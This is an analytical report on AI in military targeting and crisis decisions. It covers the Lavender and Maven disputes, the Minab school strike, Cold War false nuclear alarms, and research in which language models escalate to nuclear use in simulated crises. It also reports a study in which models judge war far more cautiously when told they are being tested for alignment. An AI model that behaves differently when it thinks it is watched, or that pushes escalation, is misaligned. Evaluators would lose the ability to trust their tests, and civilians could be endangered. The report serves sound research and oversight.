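The dispute revived in September 2026, when Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *NAZA* opened at the Venice film festival. The title is Israeli military shorthand for collateral damage. *NAZA* presents the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional (Abraham and Szor, 2026). According to Time Out (2026), one witness designed an algorithm for Lavender that detects Hamas operatives through their phones, and witnesses say the army eventually dropped its limit of 20 civilian deaths per suspect. Abraham conducts the interviews himself, and Screen Daily notes that most of the revelations had already appeared in the Guardian, +972 and Local Call. The film is therefore weak independent confirmation of the 2024 reporting, even if the testimony is sincere.

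The film also includes a claim that the IDF approved a strike that risked 500 civilian deaths. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the IDF called this completely false. On 1 October, Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026) covered a longer rebuttal, in which the IDF also denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes.

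In September the IDF said nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served. By October it was instead dismissing them as junior intelligence personnel whose testimony lacked corroboration, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This objection is fair for claims about strategy or about what a commander considered before a strike, but much weaker when an analyst describes how long he spent on his own checks.

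The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* makes a better point for the defence, that calculating expected civilian deaths does not prove an intention to kill civilians, since an army must estimate the harm in order to limit it. Abraham's sources had said that strikes depended on such a calculation, but also that software miscounted the civilians in each home and that officers sometimes bombed a house after the target had left. An estimate protects civilians only if it is reasonably accurate and the limit on expected deaths is low enough to stop some strikes.

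Casualty records offer evidence that doesn't depend on the officers' memories. According to UN figures in Abraham's report, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, came from just 1,340 families. That fits the claim that Israel often bombed people at home, though it can't establish which software, if any, was used to choose the homes.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported on a classified database of 47,653 people whom Israeli intelligence considered active militants. By May 2025, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, and Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. If everyone else was a civilian, civilians made up 83% of the dead. The IDF confirmed that the database existed. It did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but three weeks later it called them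 incorrect without explaining why.

The 83% figure is uncertain because the list omits fighters whom the army killed but could not name. If 5,000 of the 53,000 dead were such fighters, the civilian share would be 74%. +972 Magazine argues that the true share could also be higher, since the ministry had probably missed many deaths. The figure is not an error rate for Lavender, because it covers all kinds of attack and combines people whom the army misidentified with people who died because they were near a target.

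The public record shows that Israel used software to find potential targets and attacked them at an exceptional rate. It is much less clear about how closely people reviewed those targets. Several officers with somewhat independent knowledge of different parts of the process told Abraham that human review was minimal. Their accounts deserve serious weight, but he has published no logs that would show how common this was. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender unlawful. That finding depends on what the system did and how officers used it, so it cannot settle the dispute over those facts.

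The number of people who would have died without the software is even harder to establish. Ben Daniel argues that killing on this scale would have been impossible without it. He recounts that, about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the army had struck 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved ones. This suggests a shortage of targets was limiting the army's strikes. But Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and wanted the army to bring down buildings. The bombing might therefore have been just as heavy, and less selective, without Gospel or Lavender.

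The IDF could resolve much of the disagreement by letting outside investigators compare a random sample of strikes with the scores, the thresholds in force on the day of each strike, the time analysts spent and the identities of the dead. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions about its digital tools in May 2024 but had received no answer when it published its findings on the tools in *Gaza*.

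## The Minab school strike and the Maven Smart System

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to help select targets. US records still described the school as part of a naval base roughly a decade after a fence had separated the two. The original error is therefore much clearer than in Gaza, where the main dispute is over how officers used software that reportedly rated people. It is less clear whether Maven made the error at Minab more likely to lead to a strike.

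### What Maven combines and recommends

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides and examines satellite imagery, later adopted Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, according to The Independent's *We want to use it for everything*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System as a single program that combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. It can suggest possible targets and help staff rank ways of striking them, including the munitions and fuel required. Planning that took hours or days now takes minutes.

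Maven's image recognition has been unreliable in the past. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, cites reports that in 2024 its algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. The software changes quickly, so those figures may be out of date. They also measure a different task from noticing that a known building has a new use.

Maven still included Claude in February 2026, and accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts shows that Claude proposed the Minab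 site, which had reportedly been on a US target list for years.

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, said AI could help planners do hours or days of work in seconds (Defense One, 2026).

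### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a compound belonging to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up separating it from the base. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. By December 2025, a satellite image showed people playing in the yard, according to CNN reporting cited in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (袁, 2026). The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

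People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, labelled the building as military in data it passed to Central Command. They said officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. Part of the explanation for the label may be that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

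In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. US Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. These failures happened over years, without the time pressure of approving a thousand targets in a day.

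The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The DIA is supposed to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

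The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, its age can't fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 would have been taken after the fence, the entrances and the play area appeared. Someone had to look for those changes, preferably by comparing the image with an older one.

Before the war, the target databases displayed warnings that intelligence on some Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* notes that the warnings were embedded in the platform staff used to develop targets.

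CNN's sources, as 袁 relays them, also said staff had not updated the Minab record because Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts first updated the records of the most threatening targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority records were not updated, and some held intelligence a decade old. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the military had also added hundreds of new locations to its lists in the weeks before the attack.

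Refreshing the records on launchers first was reasonable, since launchers move and can kill American troops. Striking the lower-priority sites on the first day without refreshing their records is much harder to defend.

In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Its sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the report and notes that Bloomberg did not describe Maven as ordering or carrying out the attack.

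According to Defense One, one directorate at Central Command normally turns the target database into a war plan, and another uses the plan to write daily orders for the units that strike. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours. Staff can also check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted the intelligence on this target. Public accounts don't establish who approved the strike or how long that person spent on it.

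Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026).

### The strike and the death toll

The weapons were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that the US Navy fires from ships. A UN fact-finding mission found that two missiles hit the school, while Just Security, a legal and policy journal, describes three strikes. The UN mission counted 157 people killed, 123 of them children.

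Other counts differ. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of which 168 were children and 14 were adults, while Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Reuters (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva gave a figure of 150 students. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, without presenting this as final. The mission's figure is the best one for now because the mission belongs to neither side in the war, but the count could still change.

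The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the US military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions.

### The March and September accounts

In March, Albergotti's sources told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame for the strike. In September, Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role to Maven. The table compares the two accounts.

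| | Semafor, March | Bloomberg, September |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign | People involved in the Pentagon's internal review |
| Original error | Analysts missed changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to record it | Military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |
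| Part played by software | AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and staff had probably selected this one in advance | Maven included the site in its recommendations for the first day |
| Part played by people | Reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target | Some Central Command personnel placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations |
| Time | Reviewers would have looked over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours | Work on target lists fell from hours to minutes |

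The two accounts agree that the record was wrong, and neither suggests that software launched the attack. They differ over whether Maven influenced the people who could have caught the mistake.

Bloomberg's report is better evidence on this point than Semafor's. Semafor's sources mostly described how the military usually selects such targets, and Albergotti writes about what "would have" happened. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the review of this strike and spoke six months later. But the claim that "some personnel" trusted Maven too much is about the command in general. It doesn't establish that the officers who handled the Minab site trusted Maven too much, or that they would have checked the site more carefully if it had come from an ordinary list.

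Other evidence is mixed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls the role of AI unclear, but cites a preliminary assessment that the site had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the dispute is over what that person relied on.

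People can be to blame for the strike even if the software contributed to it. People wrote the record, failed to correct it and decided to ignore the warnings. They also chose to use a tool that could turn the record into a proposed strike within minutes.

### A stale record in a fast system

Nothing published so far suggests that an adaptive change, such as a retrained model, a moved threshold or a replaced component, caused the strike by putting the school on the list. The problem was stale data, since the record still described the building as it was before it changed.

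The same kind of error happened long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin". The same seems to be true of the DIA's work on Iran's navy.

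*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, from the same war, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The US military began to plan a response. Staff had used AI to produce that report, whereas the false information at Minab was much older than the software.

Maven could still have made the old error more dangerous in at least two ways. First, it could have appeared to confirm the error. An officer who sees that the DIA has labeled a building as military and that Maven recommends striking it seems to have two reasons to believe it is a legitimate target, but has only one if Maven based its recommendation on the DIA's label. The Patriot crew's unanswered IFF query before the Tornado shootdown gave the same false impression of a second source. It is not public whether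 Maven drew on anything besides the DIA's label at Minab.

The other way is through volume. If, hypothetically, one record in 500 were as wrong as Minab's, a list of 1,000 targets would contain two such sites and a list of 13,000 would contain 26. At any fixed error rate, the number of errors grows in proportion to the list. Faster planning lets an army use more of its old records in a short time. It also leaves less time for review. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor that operators' time to check targets is now "exceedingly small". Critics made much the same point at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

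Speed does not explain everything, though. Reviewers had revalidated the school for years without wartime pressure, so more time on 27 February would not necessarily have helped. They would also have needed a recent image and a reason to compare it with an old one.

Automation bias is only a partial explanation too. If CNN and Bloomberg are both right, people at Central Command accepted recommendations from one part of their software and ignored warnings from another. A general tendency to believe computers would not produce that pattern, but pressure to deliver targets would, because the recommendations helped staff meet the demand and the warnings slowed them down. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* sensibly advises that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but at Minab they already had a reason to do so in the databases.

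Some people who blame humans for the Minab strike think more AI would have prevented it. Albergotti argues that a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person.

This would take few resources and could well have worked. US forces already had software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, and it was their best tool for finding new walls. But according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally requested that comparison only after they had noticed an anomaly. Running it on every fixed target would be an obvious improvement. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom get such features because they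 "rarely ask" for them.

An automatic check only produces another alert, and commanders who bypassed the warnings about old intelligence might also have bypassed a warning about a school. But a specific warning like that would have been harder to ignore than a notice that the record was out of date.

### The check most likely to have stopped it

The earliest opportunity to remove the school from the target database was in 2019. If the analyst's note had reached the database then, the military would have had almost seven years to make the correction. That alone would make it worthwhile to connect the two systems, but the connection would help only when an analyst happens to notice a change and someone acts on the note.

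A civilian-harm specialist would have had a direct reason to look for schools beside a military base, and this one was easy to find online. But a team of nine could not have examined more than 1,000 targets in detail before the first day. The team would have needed to start months earlier or have a way to pick out the riskiest sites.

The best single check would have been to make the existing warnings binding. Once a fixed target's review date had passed, nobody could have put it on a strike list until an analyst had compared a recent image with an older one. Nobody would have needed to suspect Minab in particular, because the databases already marked old records. The rule would have had to require new evidence rather than another signature, since earlier reviewers had approved the building without correcting its record. An analyst would probably have seen the playground in the images from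 2025, but the earlier failures leave some doubt.

The amount of work would have been manageable. If each comparison took half an hour and all 1,000 targets for the first day needed one, the work would take 500 hours, or five hours each for 100 analysts. According to The New York Times, the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. The same 100 people could check all 13,000 targets from the first month in about eight working days. Each target may take longer than half an hour, but the work would still be small compared with a month of bombing.

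Commanders could object that a delay gives the enemy time to escape. This objection is strong when the target is a missile launcher, which can move, and a rule could let a named officer override the block and record the reason. It is weaker when the target is a building. A naval base can't move, although the people and boats in it can, and surprise matters most on the first day. The military could have first struck the sites whose records were current, then struck the others once analysts had checked them.

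### What the Pentagon has yet to disclose

O'Connor reported that by 26 November, more than three weeks after the midterm elections, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school.

Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which showed that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the DIA usually examines all the relevant intelligence. Three sources told CNN that by early July nobody had ordered this stage, which they called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. Another official said the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed someone independent of the agencies involved.

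That is a fair reason to have an outside investigator, but not to keep the results from people who could use them. The investigator submitted an initial report in April, and Central Command has held on to it. The official said the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years. According to CNN's sources, Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran.

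In July, senators demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the elections. President Trump has said he doesn't think there can be a conclusive report.

Kaine's letter asks why the analyst's concerns went unheeded and which procedures exist for reviewing a target once somebody has doubted it. The answers would help to explain the bad record. To explain the strike, and Maven's part in it, the Pentagon would also need to disclose:

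- when staff revalidated the building, and which images they used each time
- whether the record carried a warning on 28 February, and who decided to proceed
- whether Maven relied on anything besides the DIA's label when it recommended the site, and whether a language model had summarised any of the material
- what the approving officer saw on the screen, and for how long
- how many of Maven's recommendations staff rejected that day
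- how many other targets had records as old as Minab's, and what the missiles actually hit there.

Much of this could be published without revealing intelligence sources. The final item matters most for judging the danger to other civilians. A strike on a school full of children attracts journalists and satellite analysts, but a strike on a misidentified warehouse or family home might not. Minab could therefore be the only such error in the campaign, or just the one that outsiders found.

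## False nuclear warnings and language models in simulated crises

A mistaken strike like the one at Minab can kill more than a hundred people, but the military can still correct the record before it strikes again. A mistaken decision to start or widen a war is worse, because discovering the error may no longer help. If a leader launches missiles in response to a false warning, nobody can recall them or undo the other side's retaliation. A single faulty weapon can't do that much harm unless leaders also respond to it by launching missiles.

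*Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) therefore treats an unnecessary resort to force as a safety failure. The US system safety standard has no separate grade for it, because the top severity rating already begins at one death. Assaad and Williams know of no AI aid that directly advises leaders on whether to go to war, but AI already affects such decisions when it is used to collect and analyze intelligence, as in the AI-assisted false report about a Chinese ship.

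### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Around 1980, the US missile warning system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and radars to pick up the missiles minutes later. Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and one belonging to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Data from the satellites and one type of radar also went directly to all four posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater on that year's alarms, describes this arrangement and puts the flight time of a Soviet intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine could arrive sooner.

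On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Officials conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, but air defence fighters and the aircraft that serves as an emergency command post had already taken off.

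Brown wrote that the military had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he wrote it within two weeks of the incident and had direct access to the facts, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty circuit in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that its lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit began randomly replacing some zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their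 aircraft to start the engines.

Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the figures varied widely between posts. But the formal consultations did not end until about half an hour after the first false reading, roughly the time an intercontinental missile would have taken to arrive.

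Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. Strategic Air Command again sent crews to start their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, notes that officials contained the alarm before it led to a threat assessment conference, which would have brought in more senior officers. GAO, the congressional audit office, later testified that the faulty chip cost 46 cents and that fixing it and the testing problems cost more than $16 million.

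One alarm also reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that he was about to call the president when he learned the warning was false. It dates the alarm to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles (UPI, 2019). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow, correctly judged the warnings false. The usual explanation for them is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust to the satellites' sensors. Real missiles would have landed about half an hour after launch, so Petrov had only minutes to report. He reportedly reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Radar, which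 detects missiles later than satellites do, never confirmed the launches. Petrov's reasoning was sensible but fallible, since a real attack could begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

### Why people caught the errors

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater found that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because many steps under senior control lay between starting a bomber's engines and ordering an attack. But GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says that the recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO later testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views may be right, since Hart and Goldwater were judging how close the country came to a nuclear launch, while GAO was concerned with military moves that the Soviet Union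 might have noticed and answered.

In 1980, Brown told Carter that computers would produce misleading warnings from time to time, but that there was "no chance" they would lead to irretrievable action, TIME reports. That was too confident, because these American alarms came in peacetime, when a massive surprise attack was hard to believe. During a crisis, the same display would have matched what officers feared, much as a supposed F-14 matched what the crew of the Vincennes expected.

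The most important safeguard was the separate line from the sensors, which let officers elsewhere compare the false numbers from NORAD's computers with data that had not passed through those computers. If an AI system combined the satellite and radar data into a single threat score that replaced the separate displays, officers could no longer make this kind of check.

Assaad and Williams imagine an aid in which some models turn sensor data and intelligence into a threat analysis. This analysis goes both to the leader and to other models that suggest how to use force. An error in the analysis would then give the leader both a wrong picture of the threat and a recommendation that seems to confirm it.

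Officers were also used to doubting the system. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. A newer aid with fewer false alarms would be better in most respects, but its users would get less practice at recognising them.

The 1979 alarm is the closest precedent for an error by a language model because the test scenario showed a coherent picture of an attack, as a false report from one might. Officers needed outside evidence to reject the scenario, whereas random twos look wrong to an experienced officer.

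### Language models as national leaders

Researchers began testing language models in simulated crises before today's models existed. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign policy decision-makers for different nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear strikes were rare. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario.

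The most detailed recent simulation comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

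In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning strikes short of an attack on the enemy's homeland. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents turned a lesser choice into full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear actions for which Payne could observe the response.

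These rates partly reflect the game's rules. The side that took the more forceful action on a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models had access to the results of earlier turns, so escalation was often a reasonable way to play. Payne did not test human players under the same rules, and they might have escalated too.

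GPT-5.2 changed the most between the nine games without an explicit deadline and the twelve with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against other models rose from 0% to 75%. Claude was about equally aggressive in both conditions.

The contrast is large, but Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The deadline scenarios also included fears of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival, either of which could encourage escalation. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues more broadly that games between models escalate in such complex patterns that simple causes are hard to isolate. With only 21 games, the deadline effect is not established, but it is worth a controlled test.

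For decision aids, the models' forecasts may matter more than their moves, because an aid might be used to predict an opponent. The forecasts were often accurate but sometimes failed at the worst moment. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. An aid that relies on an opponent's past behaviour could fail in the same way when a desperate leader acts differently.

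### Language models as advisers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers to real countries rather than leaders of invented ones. The models answered questions based on 151 scenarios. In the 76 that concerned escalation, they recommended one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

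Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of the escalation answers. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to the same questions, so they can't tell whether threatening nuclear use in 22% of answers is too high.

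The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who put the same question to the same model could receive opposite advice, and neither would know unless they compared answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

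Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found far higher rates of nuclear use. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians. It said that the leadership expected to win, and it made a launch the surest way to do so. Four of the models launched in at least 83% of runs in every version of the test.

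The language a model reasoned in could greatly change how often it launched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, although it added no information about the crisis.

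GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments, which makes the effect of the set-up easy to see.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's role | Main conditions | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Forceful actions gain territory | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | Leader | Same scoring, but different scenarios and limited time | Every game |
| Touchent | Adviser | The leadership expects to win, and the opponent can't retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
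| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | One recommendation to a real country, with no score | Under 2% of answers on escalation |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one in a single question. Still, the range is too wide for GPT-5.2 to have one tendency towards nuclear war. The label "adviser" does not explain the difference, since the model had that role in both the most and the least warlike results. The goal and the options seem to matter more.

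### The newest models and the effect of being tested

Maxim Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) includes the newest models in these experiments. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost across 32 scenarios, and each model rated every scenario ten times.

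The models' average rating for willingness to start a war was 20.7. Chupilkin then repeated the test with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values." Every model's rating fell, and the average dropped to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The models' apparent priorities also changed. The chance of success had the greatest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the greatest influence on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the chance of success had less influence, and not every model gave more weight to civilian deaths.

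The scenarios were very simple, with each factor set only to "low" or "high", so the ratings are weak evidence of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The comparison between the two conditions is more useful. If a military tests an aid with prompts that make the test obvious, the aid may look more restrained than it will be in service.

### From simulations to real advice

When a model plays a leader, its choices take effect directly, whereas a decision aid's recommendation goes to a person who may reject it. None of these experiments measured what real leaders or their staff would do with a model's advice, so they can't establish how often a model would cause a war. To find out, researchers would need to give experienced officials the same crisis with and without an aid and compare their decisions.

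An aid can influence a crisis without making the decision. It may summarise the enemy's behaviour, predict the response to a threat or draft the list of options. Jensen and colleagues warn that if a model often lists a nuclear threat as an option, leaders may come to see it as a normal choice. An official who rejects the model's first choice might settle on a slightly milder option from the same list.

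A real crisis also affects what users write in the prompt. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some of their scenarios that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. A frightened official might well write something similar, which could make the aid more likely to recommend escalation when a second opinion is most needed.

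Human leaders also escalate and misread their opponents. An aid can therefore be useful without being perfectly restrained, as long as it improves the decisions people would otherwise make. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with experts is too old to show whether current models would do so. Payne's games provide a small piece of evidence in favour of aids. In one game, Claude identified that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack, and it de-escalated, though it escalated in another game after identifying a similar spiral.

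### Using software to slow a crisis

The best argument for using AI in nuclear warning is that it could expose false alarms. Simple software helped do this after the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD added programs that checked each outgoing message against the original data, and an alert that went off whenever a message reported attacking missiles. It also changed the format of its test messages so that they no longer resembled attack reports. An AI aid could compare every satellite and radar feed within seconds, point out contradictions and look for innocent explanations, such as a scheduled exercise or unusual sunlight.

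Letting the aid confirm an attack would be much riskier. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers assessed possible threats at a rate of about 98 a year. An aid that wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of them would produce a false warning about once a decade. If one in 100,000 of these possible threats were a real attack, about 99 of every 100 confirmations would be false, even if the aid never missed an attack.

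The aid could also dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater defended the decision to start the bombers' engines because the crews would have had only minutes to escape, and starting an engine does not commit anyone to an attack. A sensible rule would let the aid call for more checks before an irreversible step but not let it block reversible measures that protect the forces. Those measures can still alarm an opponent who sees them, as the accidents in Payne's games illustrate, so commanders would need to limit them.

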